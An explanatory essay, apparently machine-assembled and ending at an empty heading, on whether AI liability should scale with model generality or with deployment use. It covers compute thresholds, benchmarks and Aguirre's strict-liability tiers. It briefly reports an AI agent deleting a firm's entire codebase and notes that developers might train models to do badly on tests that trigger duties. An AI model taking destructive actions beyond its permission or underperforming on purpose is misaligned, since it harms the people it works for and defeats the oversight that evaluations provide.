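# Whether responsibility for AI harms should follow how general a model is or how it is used

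## The question and the terms needed to follow it

When an AI system causes harm, several companies and people have usually contributed to it, and courts and lawmakers must decide which of them should have prevented the harm and which should pay. They and scholars disagree about whether these responsibilities should increase with the range of tasks a model can perform or with the risks of its particular use.

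Any rule assigning responsibility for AI harms needs a trigger, the fact that brings a person or product under the rule. In a capability-based rule, the trigger is a property of the model, such as its generality. Generality is the range of tasks a model can perform, including tasks nobody specifically trained it for. In a use-based rule, the trigger is the purpose or setting of deployment, such as hiring or hospital triage. Some lawmakers would instead use a property of the company, and bind any developer above a certain revenue or research budget.

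When most AI models did one job, such as scoring credit, a rule about the model was also a rule about its use, so the choice hardly arose. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, describe how developers often built such models with their customers, so both could foresee what might go wrong. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model broad enough to go into many different products. The developer of such a model mostly cannot foresee what its customers will do with it.

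### From the developer to the person harmed

Several parties usually handle a general model before it reaches anyone it could harm. The *developer* trains it. An *integrator* builds it into a product by writing its standing instructions, connecting it to databases and tools, and sometimes fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data). The *deployer* is the person or organisation that puts the product to use under its own authority, and the *user* is the person who types the questions. The product often also affects people who never use it, such as a patient or a rejected job applicant.

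One company can hold several of these positions. A developer that runs a public chatbot on its own model is also the integrator and deployer. Sometimes nobody holds a position. A person who uses AI for a private, non-professional purpose is not a deployer under the EU's definitions, which *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies to 1,901 AI incidents. If someone takes medical advice from a chatbot at home, no hospital is involved, and the only businesses a duty could bind are the ones that built and ran the chatbot.

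The names of these roles vary by source. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists the three roles in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, as model provider, system provider and deployer, which correspond roughly to developer, integrator and deployer.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) compares what developers, integrators and users know. Developers know the limitations and known failure modes of their models but not how customers will use them. Integrators, which the paper calls deployers, are often smaller and less technically able, but they customise the models for the settings where harm occurs. Users know best what they want from the product but may not know about any of the faults that developers or integrators have already found. These gaps exist partly because suppliers keep what they know about risks commercially confidential.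 A supplier may also have created a risk without realising it, and some risks appear only once the product is running because they come from the way two suppliers' components interact.

Control is also divided among several parties. The developer decides what goes into training and, if it hosts the model, can change or withdraw it. The integrator chooses the instructions, filters and tools, while the deployer decides whether a nurse checks the answer. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) draws a technical distinction between a *model*, which is the trained parameters and their architecture, and a *system*, which adds the interface, the configuration and whatever else connects the model to the world. A Shanghai court relied on much the same distinction in September 2025 when it convicted the two developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material.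 The court traced the output to components of the app and faulted the app's developers rather than the underlying model.

Reed and colleagues conclude that placing all responsibility on one party would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. This is a persuasive reason for legislators to divide responsibility, but it does not show them how. Dividing responsibility can also go wrong. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that software suppliers have in some settings passed responsibility for risk management to end-users who had little practical control.

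### Duties before the harm, payment after it

A *preventive duty* requires action before any harm occurs, such as testing a model, documenting it, and reporting its risks to a regulator. *Liability* is the obligation to pay for harm after it has happened. People often argue for "responsibility" without saying which they mean, even though an argument that supports one may not support the other.

Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably evaluate a general model before release, because its behaviour depends on prompts, fine-tuning and surroundings that do not exist yet. If they are right, a duty to test the model on its own will catch fewer problems than its drafters hope. The argument barely affects liability, because by the time a claim reaches court the use has happened and the judge can examine it.

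Damages cannot undo a mass-casualty attack, so the risk of irreversible harm is a reason to impose duties before release rather than rely on lawsuits. Wang and colleagues, who are generally sceptical of rules aimed at models, accept that remedies after the fact may be inadequate for catastrophic risks. For ordinary harms, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that somebody must be liable afterwards, because even a sophisticated list of risks cannot anticipate harms that emerge only in deployment.

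The same distinction limits what expert opinion can show. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts, conducted over three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged users and affected people the most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave the highest responsibility for addressing those risks to general-purpose AI developers and to governance bodies such as regulators. The survey defined responsibility by who *can* address a risk, who *should*, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen, not by who should pay for the harm. The result therefore gives some support to preventive duties on developers, but very little to any particular liability rule.

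### Four standards of liability

Tort law, which lets injured people sue those who harmed them, already covers much of the harm AI causes. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in July 2026 that English law is largely adequate without a special AI regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Four standards come up repeatedly.

*Negligence* is liability for carelessness. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and so caused an injury. *Negligence Torts*, a textbook chapter from VCU Libraries, gives the example of a house painter whose bucket of paint lands on the homeowner's car. The painter's liability depends on whether a reasonable professional would have taken more care.

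*Product liability* is based on a defect in the product rather than on the seller's conduct. If a new toaster catches fire because of bad wiring, the buyer doesn't have to show that anyone at the factory was careless. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, an American claimant generally has to prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective at the time, and that the defect caused the injury. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this kind of liability to software, for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, among other things, when they decide this, so use matters even when liability is based on the product.

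*Strict liability* is any liability that does not depend on proof of carelessness. Product liability is a limited form of it, because the claimant must still prove a defect. Wider forms do not require a defect either. For example, a tiger's owner is liable if it mauls a neighbour, even if the cage was sound. In proposals about AI developers, "strict liability" can mean either of these very different versions. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes applying strict or product liability where the AI served purely as a tool, and inquiring into fault where a court can reconstruct how a person and an AI system planned the action together.

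*Joint and several liability* lets a victim of several wrongdoers collect the full loss from any one of them. If two careless drivers collide and injure a cyclist, causing $100,000 in losses, the cyclist may collect the full sum from either driver, who can then pursue the other for a share. If the other driver is bankrupt, the one who paid bears the whole loss. The EU directive adopts this rule wherever two or more businesses are liable under it for the same damage, which matters because a chain may include both a small integrator and a very rich developer.

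### Generality, capability and autonomy

Talk of "powerful AI" tends to conflate generality, capability and autonomy. *Capability* is how well a model performs a given task. *Autonomy* is how far a system can carry out multi-step actions without human direction. Any of the three can be high while the others are low.

Aguirre (2025) distinguishes capability, which he calls "intelligence", from generality and autonomy in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building systems that combine all three. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, borrows the scheme and supplies examples. AlphaFold, a model that predicts how proteins fold, is highly capable but does nothing else. A self-driving car acts on its own for long stretches but can only drive. A chatbot can explain a tax form and then debug a program, but in its plain form it responds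 only when a person types.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores autonomy and generality separately, on scales that run up to 5. It gives Waymo's driverless car a 4 for autonomy and a 2 for generality, and ChatGPT-3.5, an older chatbot, a 2 for autonomy and a 3 for generality.

Generality and capability are distinct properties, but measures of generality depend on capability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel start from a definition by Morris and colleagues, who count the tasks on which a system reaches "a target performance threshold". Raising the threshold therefore makes the same model count as narrower. Morris and colleagues also sorted systems into two classes, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five levels. Duties can rise with generality only if it is measured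 in degrees, because a yes-or-no property can only determine whether a duty applies.

Autonomy, unlike generality, depends heavily on what an integrator attaches to the model. An AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades could execute them if it were connected to an exchange. Reed and colleagues describe *AI agents*, systems that pursue a goal by acting through outside tools, as having "solution autonomy", meaning that the user sets the goal and the agent chooses how to reach it. New tools may greatly change the consequences of a mistake while leaving the underlying model about as general as before.

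### Four cases

Four hypothetical deployments make the two kinds of rule easier to compare. Three use the same broad model. A shop puts it on its website as a customer-service chat. A hospital uses it for triage, to help nurses decide which patients need a doctor soonest. A software firm runs it as a coding agent, with permission to write and execute programs on a live network. The fourth deployment uses a narrow tool that can only read hospital scans.

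| Case | What a regulator asks under a capability-based rule | What a regulator asks under a use-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shop chat | How general is the underlying model, and who trained it? | What can a customer lose through a wrong answer? |
| Triage assistant | The same, about the same model | Does the product influence who gets urgent care, and does a nurse check it? |
| Coding agent | The same again, perhaps with a question about autonomy | Which systems can the agent reach, and whose are they? |
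| Scan reader | How general is a model that performs one task? | Does the product influence a diagnosis, and does a doctor check it? |

A capability-based rule groups the shop chat with the triage assistant and the coding agent because all three use the same model. A use-based rule groups the triage assistant with the scan reader because both affect the care of hospital patients. The two rules also tend to bind different people. A rule about the model applies most naturally to the developer, who may never have heard of the hospital, while a rule about triage applies most naturally to the hospital and its integrator.

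The *2026 Singapore Consensus* cites a real case like the coding agent example, in which an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. A company in that position would have no claim under the new EU directive, however obvious the defect, because the directive compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. The company would have to sue for breach of contract or negligence.

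### What "proportionate" regulation means

People on every side of the debate ask for *proportionate* regulation, meaning burdens matched to risk. Saeri and colleagues cite the standard version from risk management, in which an organisation weights each possible harm by its likelihood and allocates effort in proportion to the result:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{probability of harm} \times \text{size of the loss}$$

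Suppose the broad model gives a seriously wrong answer once in a thousand conversations. In the shop, each such answer costs £40 in refunds, so the expected harm is 0.001 × £40, or 4 pence a conversation. In triage, suppose one wrong answer in fifty delays urgent treatment, at a loss of £100,000 each time. The expected harm is then 0.001 × 0.02 × £100,000, or £2 a conversation, which is fifty times as much from the same model with the same error rate. Saeri and colleagues likewise argue that a technical failure that is negligible in one sector can be catastrophic in another.

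Counted per conversation, then, use looks like the better guide to risk. But the developer's model is running in thousands of settings at once, and its total expected harm is a sum over all of them:

$$H = \sum_i n_i \, p_i \, L_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of conversations in use $i$, $p_i$ is the chance that a given conversation ends in harm, and $L_i$ is the loss when it does. A flaw in the model can raise $p_i$ in many uses at once. A regulator who examines one use at a time sees only one term of the sum. The model's generality roughly indicates how many terms there could be, including terms for uses that no legislator thought to list.

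Proportionality is compatible with either rule. Aguirre would demand extensive safety guarantees for the most capable and dangerous systems and "proportionate oversight" for weaker or more specialised ones. Wang and colleagues would base scrutiny on the application and its consequences, and let the model's technical properties trigger it only as a last resort. Both match burdens to risk but disagree about what best indicates that risk.

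They may also have different risks in mind. The Singapore Consensus treats even a self-driving car that outperforms every human driver as a negligible risk for loss of human control over AI, because driving is all it can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade systems on their ability to affect the world, and they give Waymo's car a 4, the highest score among the four systems they rate and a step above a version of the general-purpose model Claude equipped with tools. A self-driving car can still run somebody over, so a burden of responsibility sized for one of these risks will be badly wrong for the other.

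## How a law can measure how general a model is

A law can make responsibility rise with generality only if someone can determine how general a model is, and duties meant to prevent harm require knowing this before the model goes on sale. Legislators have mostly relied on written definitions and the amount of computation used in training. Researchers have also proposed sets of tests and statistical measures from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities.

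### Definitions in words

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model must be one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", according to the extract in *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024). The definition doesn't set a number of tasks, a passing score, or a test for whether two tasks are distinct. Translating between any two of fifty languages could therefore count as one task, or as 2,450 if each direction between each pair of languages is a separate task.

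*Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) compares four ways to turn "distinct tasks" into a usable test: counting the tasks a system performs, measuring how well it performs them, checking how readily it adapts to new ones, and looking for abilities that nobody trained it to have. These methods can give different results for the same model. A model that answers legal questions badly at first, but well after an afternoon of fine-tuning, would pass on adaptability and fail on performance.

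California's statute on frontier models, which CounselStack reproduces, defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed "for generality of output", and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". This definition depends partly on what the developer intended and partly on what the model could become after more work. The EU definition depends on what the model can already do, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". A developer that sold a broad model purely as a contract-review tool could argue in California that it had not designed the model for generality, but it would have almost no argument in the EU.

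The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model uses the word "including" to introduce training on a large amount of data with self-supervision (learning to predict missing parts of raw data, without human labels). That makes this kind of training an example, so a model that became broad in another way would still count. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2024) instead lists the large amount of data and the self-supervision as conditions of the definition.

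Definitions also tend to include features that have little to do with breadth. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses six features in its definition: scale, variety of tasks, training on unlabelled data, use as a foundation for other systems, high performance, and market reach with its associated risk. Only variety of tasks describes how general a model is. The paper does distinguish general models from frontier models, which are at or near the best of their time, and notes that a model can be general without being a frontier model.

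Courts can apply a written definition to models that nobody foresaw when the legislature passed it, but a developer whose model is near the boundary cannot tell in advance which side it falls on. The EU has therefore added numerical thresholds. An explanatory recital in the AI Act treats a model as significantly general if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines instead presume that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The written definition can override this presumption. In the guidelines' example, a speech-transcription model exceeds the compute threshold but isn't general-purpose, because it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

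### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. For most language models a simple formula gives a good estimate:

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations.

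The formula gives $6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text, it gives $3.6 \times 10^{25}$. The table compares these two models, and two real ones whose sizes their developers published, with three legal thresholds. The Commission's guidelines presume that a model is general-purpose above $10^{23}$ operations, the AI Act presumes "systemic risk" and adds duties above $10^{25}$, and a foundation model becomes a "frontier model" in California above $10^{26}$.

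| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Above $10^{23}$ | Above $10^{25}$ | Above $10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | Yes | No | No |
| Hypothetical, medium | 70 billion | 15 trillion | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ | Yes | No | No |
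| Hypothetical, large | 400 billion | 15 trillion | $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes | Yes | No |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and only those 37 billion count in the formula. A rule based on total parameters would treat it as larger than the 400-billion-parameter model, although training it took about a tenth as much computation.

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware. Ten thousand chips that each perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The developer knows these figures before training starts, which is earlier than any other candidate measure is available, and a regulator can check them against chip orders and electricity bills.

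Compute measures the resources used in training, though, and a developer can use it to train a narrow model as easily as a broad one. The transcription model in the Commission's guidelines used $10^{24}$ operations, three times as many as GPT-3, which could write verse, translate and answer trivia questions. Breadth depends far more on the variety of the training data than on compute. Compute works as a proxy for generality mainly because the companies that use the most compute have so far used it to train broad models.

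### How a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less arithmetic, through better data, better model designs and better training methods. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. If a result takes $C_0$ operations today, then after $t$ years it takes

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{6^{\,t}}$$

After two years the divisor is 36, so what took $10^{26}$ operations takes about $2.8 \times 10^{24}$. Matching a model that just met California's definition would then take well under the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$, and the compute required would have fallen below that threshold after about 15 months. The rate is uncertain, though. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had earlier estimated that the required compute halves roughly every eight months, which is a factor of eight over two years and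 would bring $10^{26}$ down to $1.25 \times 10^{25}$. On either estimate, if a legislature revisits its threshold every five years, the number will no longer correspond to the level of ability it did when it was set.

A fixed line can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford a run of $10^{25}$ operations, and many of the resulting models will be ordinary for their time. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above that line by the end of 2028. They found that a relative line, set at a tenth of the largest training run to date, would cover a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. But a relative line works only if the size of the largest run is reliably known, and a developer's duties could change because a competitor trained a larger model.

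### Reasoning models and compute at run time

Another problem is that a model's size can be a poor guide to how well it performs. An early example came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller, cheaper model called o1-mini. Both learned to work through a problem at length before answering through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. On AIME, an American school mathematics competition, OpenAI reported a score of 70.0% for o1-mini and 44.6% for o1-preview.

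Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that frontier models' scores on its capabilities index have risen by 14 points a year since these releases, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason in this way. Reasoning may not be the whole explanation. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-mini came out, and says only that it "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

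Such models also use far more arithmetic when they run. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model uses about $7 \times 10^{13}$ operations on a 500-token answer. If it first reasons for 50,000 tokens, the reasoning takes a hundred times as many operations and may let it solve a problem it would otherwise have got wrong. None of this is training compute. Two customers could rent the same model, with the same legal classification, and get very different capability from it by allowing it very different amounts of reasoning.

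DeepSeek built R1, released in January 2025, by adding reasoning training to its DeepSeek-V3 model, and reported results comparable to those of OpenAI's o1. Training the base model had taken about a third of the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ floating-point operations.

Legislators can include the compute used for some of the newer methods in a model's total. California's definition already adds fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" to the original training run. A recital in the AI Act also mentions synthetic data, meaning training text generated by another model. California's wording doesn't, so it is open to interpretation whether a large model's compute counts towards the total of a small model trained on its output. This matters because a developer can train a small model this way with little additional compute.

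### The argument over compute thresholds

*Training Compute Thresholds*, by Heim and Koessler, was the main defence of compute thresholds in 2024. They argued that compute correlates with capability and risk, is easy to quantify, is hard to evade without giving up performance, and can be measured before a model exists. They wanted to use it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not as a measure of danger. The developer's obligations would then depend on the results of testing the model itself.

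Hooker (2024), who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, disagreed in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She pointed to small models that outperform much larger predecessors, and to improvements from better data, tools and run-time methods that add little to training compute. She thought the relation between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast to support a fixed threshold. If governments used thresholds at all, she preferred that they be updated as the field changes and combined with other measures of risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took a position between these two. It concluded that training compute was the most attractive of the thresholds based on development cost, but that it was best combined with other metrics.

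The evidence since then has mostly favoured Hooker's account of the trend. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under $10^{26}$ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026). He also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability, and that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. The total includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a clarification relayed in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

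California's line counts the same stages of training, so most of these models would fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model, including some that were at the frontier in the ordinary sense. As a reply to the post pointed out, the largest ones may still exceed the line, since Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's releases. The statement is also little help in judging which models exceed the EU's lower line, because a model can take under $10^{26}$ operations to train and still be far above $10^{25}$.

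This is a serious problem for the idea of a first filter. Catching harmless models does little damage, because closer testing will clear them, but a filter that misses the models it is meant to find has failed. A lower line would restore much of the protection, but it would mean examining many more models and lowering the line again every year or two. backslashN is more pessimistic about international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because the compute that an unmonitored group needs to become dangerous may be close to what such a group can get. Kaplan himself still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so it remains informative about what a company can do, even as it becomes less informative about any one model.

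California may be moving away from a single threshold. In November 2026 the state's Governor announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. That cap would depend on what a developer does with a model, regardless of what the model cost to train.

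### Measuring the trained model by its loss

Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers should adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*. This is a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$, its loss over $n$ tokens is

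$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of $\ln 8$, or about 2.08. People often convert loss to *perplexity*, $e^L$, which here is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower values of either measure mean better predictions. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would commit not to cross a given limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

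Loss is a better measure than compute because it reflects better data and methods as well as more arithmetic. If a company learns to train the same model for a sixth of the cost, its compute falls but its loss stays the same. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply and plotted it alongside a capabilities index. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

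Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage of training that turned o1-mini and R1 into strong reasoners. It also varies with the text a company tests on and how its software divides words into tokens, so two companies' figures are comparable only if both are the same. Because the loss is an average, a model could lower it by becoming better at everything or by becoming much better at computer code alone.

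These proposals are meant to slow or pace development, and nobody in the exchange suggested loss as a trigger for liability. The same goes for Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which would track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company allocates its compute. These facts about a company's operations could support duties on the company, but they don't show how many different things a model can do.

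### Tests across many domains

The most direct way to measure how general a model is is to test it on many different tasks. MMLU, a set of four-option questions published in 2020, covers 57 subjects from law to physics. Random guessing scores 25%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

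If a legislature in 2020 had defined a general model as one that scores 80% on MMLU, no model would have qualified for over two years, and then almost every serious language model would have. After that, the definition would not have separated good models from excellent ones. A published test also gives developers a reason to train for it, or to train a model to do badly on it if a high score brings duties.

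The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to outlast any single test by merging many of them. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that it uses *item response theory*, which psychometricians developed to compare people who have sat different exams. In a simple version, the chance that a model with ability $\theta$ passes a test item of difficulty $b$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $a$ is how sharply the item separates strong from weak. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With $a = 1$, a model two units above the difficulty passes about 88% of the time. A statistician fits the abilities and difficulties together from whatever results exist, so not every model has to take every test, and new, harder tests can join the scale as old ones wear out.

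This produces a single score for ability, which is a problem for a law about generality because a model that is good at everything and one that is excellent at half of it can get similar scores. Epoch AI has therefore computed separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Across most generations, Claude models have scored higher in software engineering and lower in mathematics than their general scores would predict, though the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of their general scores. The gap between such scores is a crude measure of unevenness, and might be closer than the headline index to what a legislator means by generality. But the index ranks difficulty by what is hard for AI models, which may differ greatly from what is hard for people.

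### Statistical measures of breadth

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, has worked for years on separating how general a system is from how capable it is. Hernández-Orallo, Loe, Cheke and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, start by sorting tasks by difficulty. Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks at difficulty $h$ that a system solves. Its capability is the total area under that curve, and its spread is a kind of standard deviation:

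$$\Psi = \int \psi(h)\,dh \qquad S = \sqrt{2\int h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}$$

Generality is $1/S$. By this definition, a system is general if it solves nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and nearly nothing beyond it.

For example, two models might be tested on tasks rated from 0 to 10 in difficulty. The first solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above. The second solves every task in half the subjects and none in the rest, so it solves half the tasks at every level. Both have a capability of 5 and would get the same mark on an ordinary exam. The first model's spread is $\sqrt{25 - 25} = 0$, so its generality has no upper limit. The second model's spread is $\sqrt{50 - 25} = 5$, so its generality is 0.2.

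This measure separates generality from capability more cleanly than any other on offer. But a weak model that could do all of the easiest tasks and nothing harder would also have a spread of zero. Duties that rose with $1/S$ would then fall as heavily on it as on the best model in the world, which few legislators would want. The EU definition avoids this by requiring a model to perform its tasks "competently", but that brings capability back in and raises the question of how competent a model must be.

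The result also depends on how difficulty is measured. Some measures, such as capability indices, rate a task as harder the more often AI models fail it. If models share the same strange gaps, the tasks in those gaps will count as hard, so the models' abilities will look even. A scale based on what humans find difficult would show those abilities as uneven.

Later work has tried to fix the scale independently of both. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi, Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) rate test questions on 18 kinds of demand, including reasoning, attention and specialist knowledge. They rated some 16,000 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, then found the level of each demand at which each model succeeds half the time. This gives each model a profile instead of a single score, and the profile predicts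 fairly well whether the model will succeed on a question it hasn't seen. The ratings also showed that benchmarks often test something other than what their names suggest. One benchmark meant to measure logical reasoning also depended on specialist knowledge.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published a framework by Burden and colleagues (2025) that attempts to turn this kind of profile into a legal classification. As Sun and colleagues summarise it, a general-purpose model should have four groups of abilities: directing attention and searching, understanding and composing material, learning and forming abstract concepts, and reasoning with numbers and logic. Burden and colleagues test existing models for these abilities and recommend thresholds and metrics. Their framework comes much closer than a compute figure to measuring what the AI Act describes. A regulator could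 tell the speech-transcription model from a chatbot by testing them, without an exception in the guidelines.

Such a profile would also cost more than a cheap proxy, because somebody has to choose the questions, keep them secret, decide how much thinking time and which tools to allow, and repeat the tests after each substantial update. It would come later too, since a developer can't know the result until it has trained the model. Regulators would probably use profiles to settle disputed cases and to check whether the proxy still catches the right models, while the proxy would continue to sort most models.

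### Breadth and danger

A regulator that could measure generality perfectly would still misjudge some of the most dangerous models, because a narrow model can be hazardous. Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, took a model that designs drug molecules and normally avoids toxic ones, and changed it to favor toxicity. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including the nerve agent VX. Someone would still have to make the molecules, which is difficult, but the model proposed them without any broader abilities.

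Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. Its training took about $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, well short of $10^{25}$. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data because of the risk of misuse. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of $10^{23}$ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as Evo 2, a thousand times lower than its general threshold of $10^{26}$.

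The definition of catastrophic risk in California's statute includes expert-level help with a biological weapon only if the help comes from a frontier model, according to the text in CounselStack. A frontier model must be a foundation model designed for generality, so the definition would not cover the same help from a specialised biology model, however large the model was.

Under their own safety policies, AI companies test models directly for particular dangerous abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reviews policies from twelve developers and describes thresholds for abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, replicating autonomously or automating AI research. Developers strengthen their safeguards as a model approaches a threshold. Breadth matters under these policies only because a broad model has more chances to acquire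 one of the listed abilities unintentionally. That is a good reason to test broad models first, but it only weakly supports making duties increase steadily with breadth.

GPT-3, by contrast, was remarkably broad for 2020 but not very capable. It was trained with $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which would put it above the Commission's current threshold for a general-purpose model. Yet it answered fewer than half of the MMLU questions correctly and would be of little use to anyone planning a mass-casualty attack. But a hospital that used it for triage would endanger patients because it would so often be wrong. The risk of misuse grows as a model becomes more capable, while the risk of ordinary error usually shrinks, so a single scale of duties that rises with capability or breadth cannot fit both risks.

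## Proposals to make liability rise with generality

A rule based on breadth alone would treat a weak chatbot like a dangerous one, so people who want heavier liability for broad models combine generality with other properties. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous, and he wants the law to burden these systems heavily enough that companies build something safer instead.

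### Strict liability where three properties meet

Aguirre's scheme would treat creating or operating a highly general, capable and autonomous system as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, the legal category that covers blasting with dynamite. Liability would be strict, with no need to prove a defect, and joint and several among the companies that built, supplied or hosted the model. End users would be exempt, though Aguirre doesn't explain whether a hospital that gives its nurses a triage assistant is an end user or a supplier. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre includes personal liability because he expects ordinary lawsuits to take years and end in fines that barely affect large companies.

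A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability through any one of several safe harbours:

- The system is *weak*, meaning roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks.
- It is *narrow*, with a fixed and quite limited set of tasks that its developer specifically trained it for.
- It is *passive*, with very little ability to act or carry out multi-step tasks without a person's direct involvement, even after modest modification.
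- It is *small*, with compute at least ten times below the caps Aguirre proposes for all AI. That means no more than $10^{26}$ operations in training and $10^{19}$ operations a second when running.
- Its developer can guarantee that it is safe and controllable, by mathematical proof or by a risk analysis that finds negligible expected harm.

A developer would only have to supply credible estimates to claim the compute safe harbour. The other safe harbours require a *safety case*, a reasoned argument backed by evidence, which a government agency or an accredited auditor must approve.

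A system would avoid strict liability if it lacked generality, capability or autonomy. A driverless car is autonomous but narrow, and a limited personal assistant may be general and autonomous but weak, so neither would face strict liability. Generality therefore raises liability only in a system that is already capable and autonomous.

The compute safe harbour may now be wider than Aguirre intended, because some of the frontier models that Kaplan described could meet the training half of the test. But Aguirre counts compute more broadly than most laws do, including data preparation and, where a small model learns from a larger model's output, the larger model's training. This closes a gap in California's wording.

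### The four cases in Aguirre's tiers

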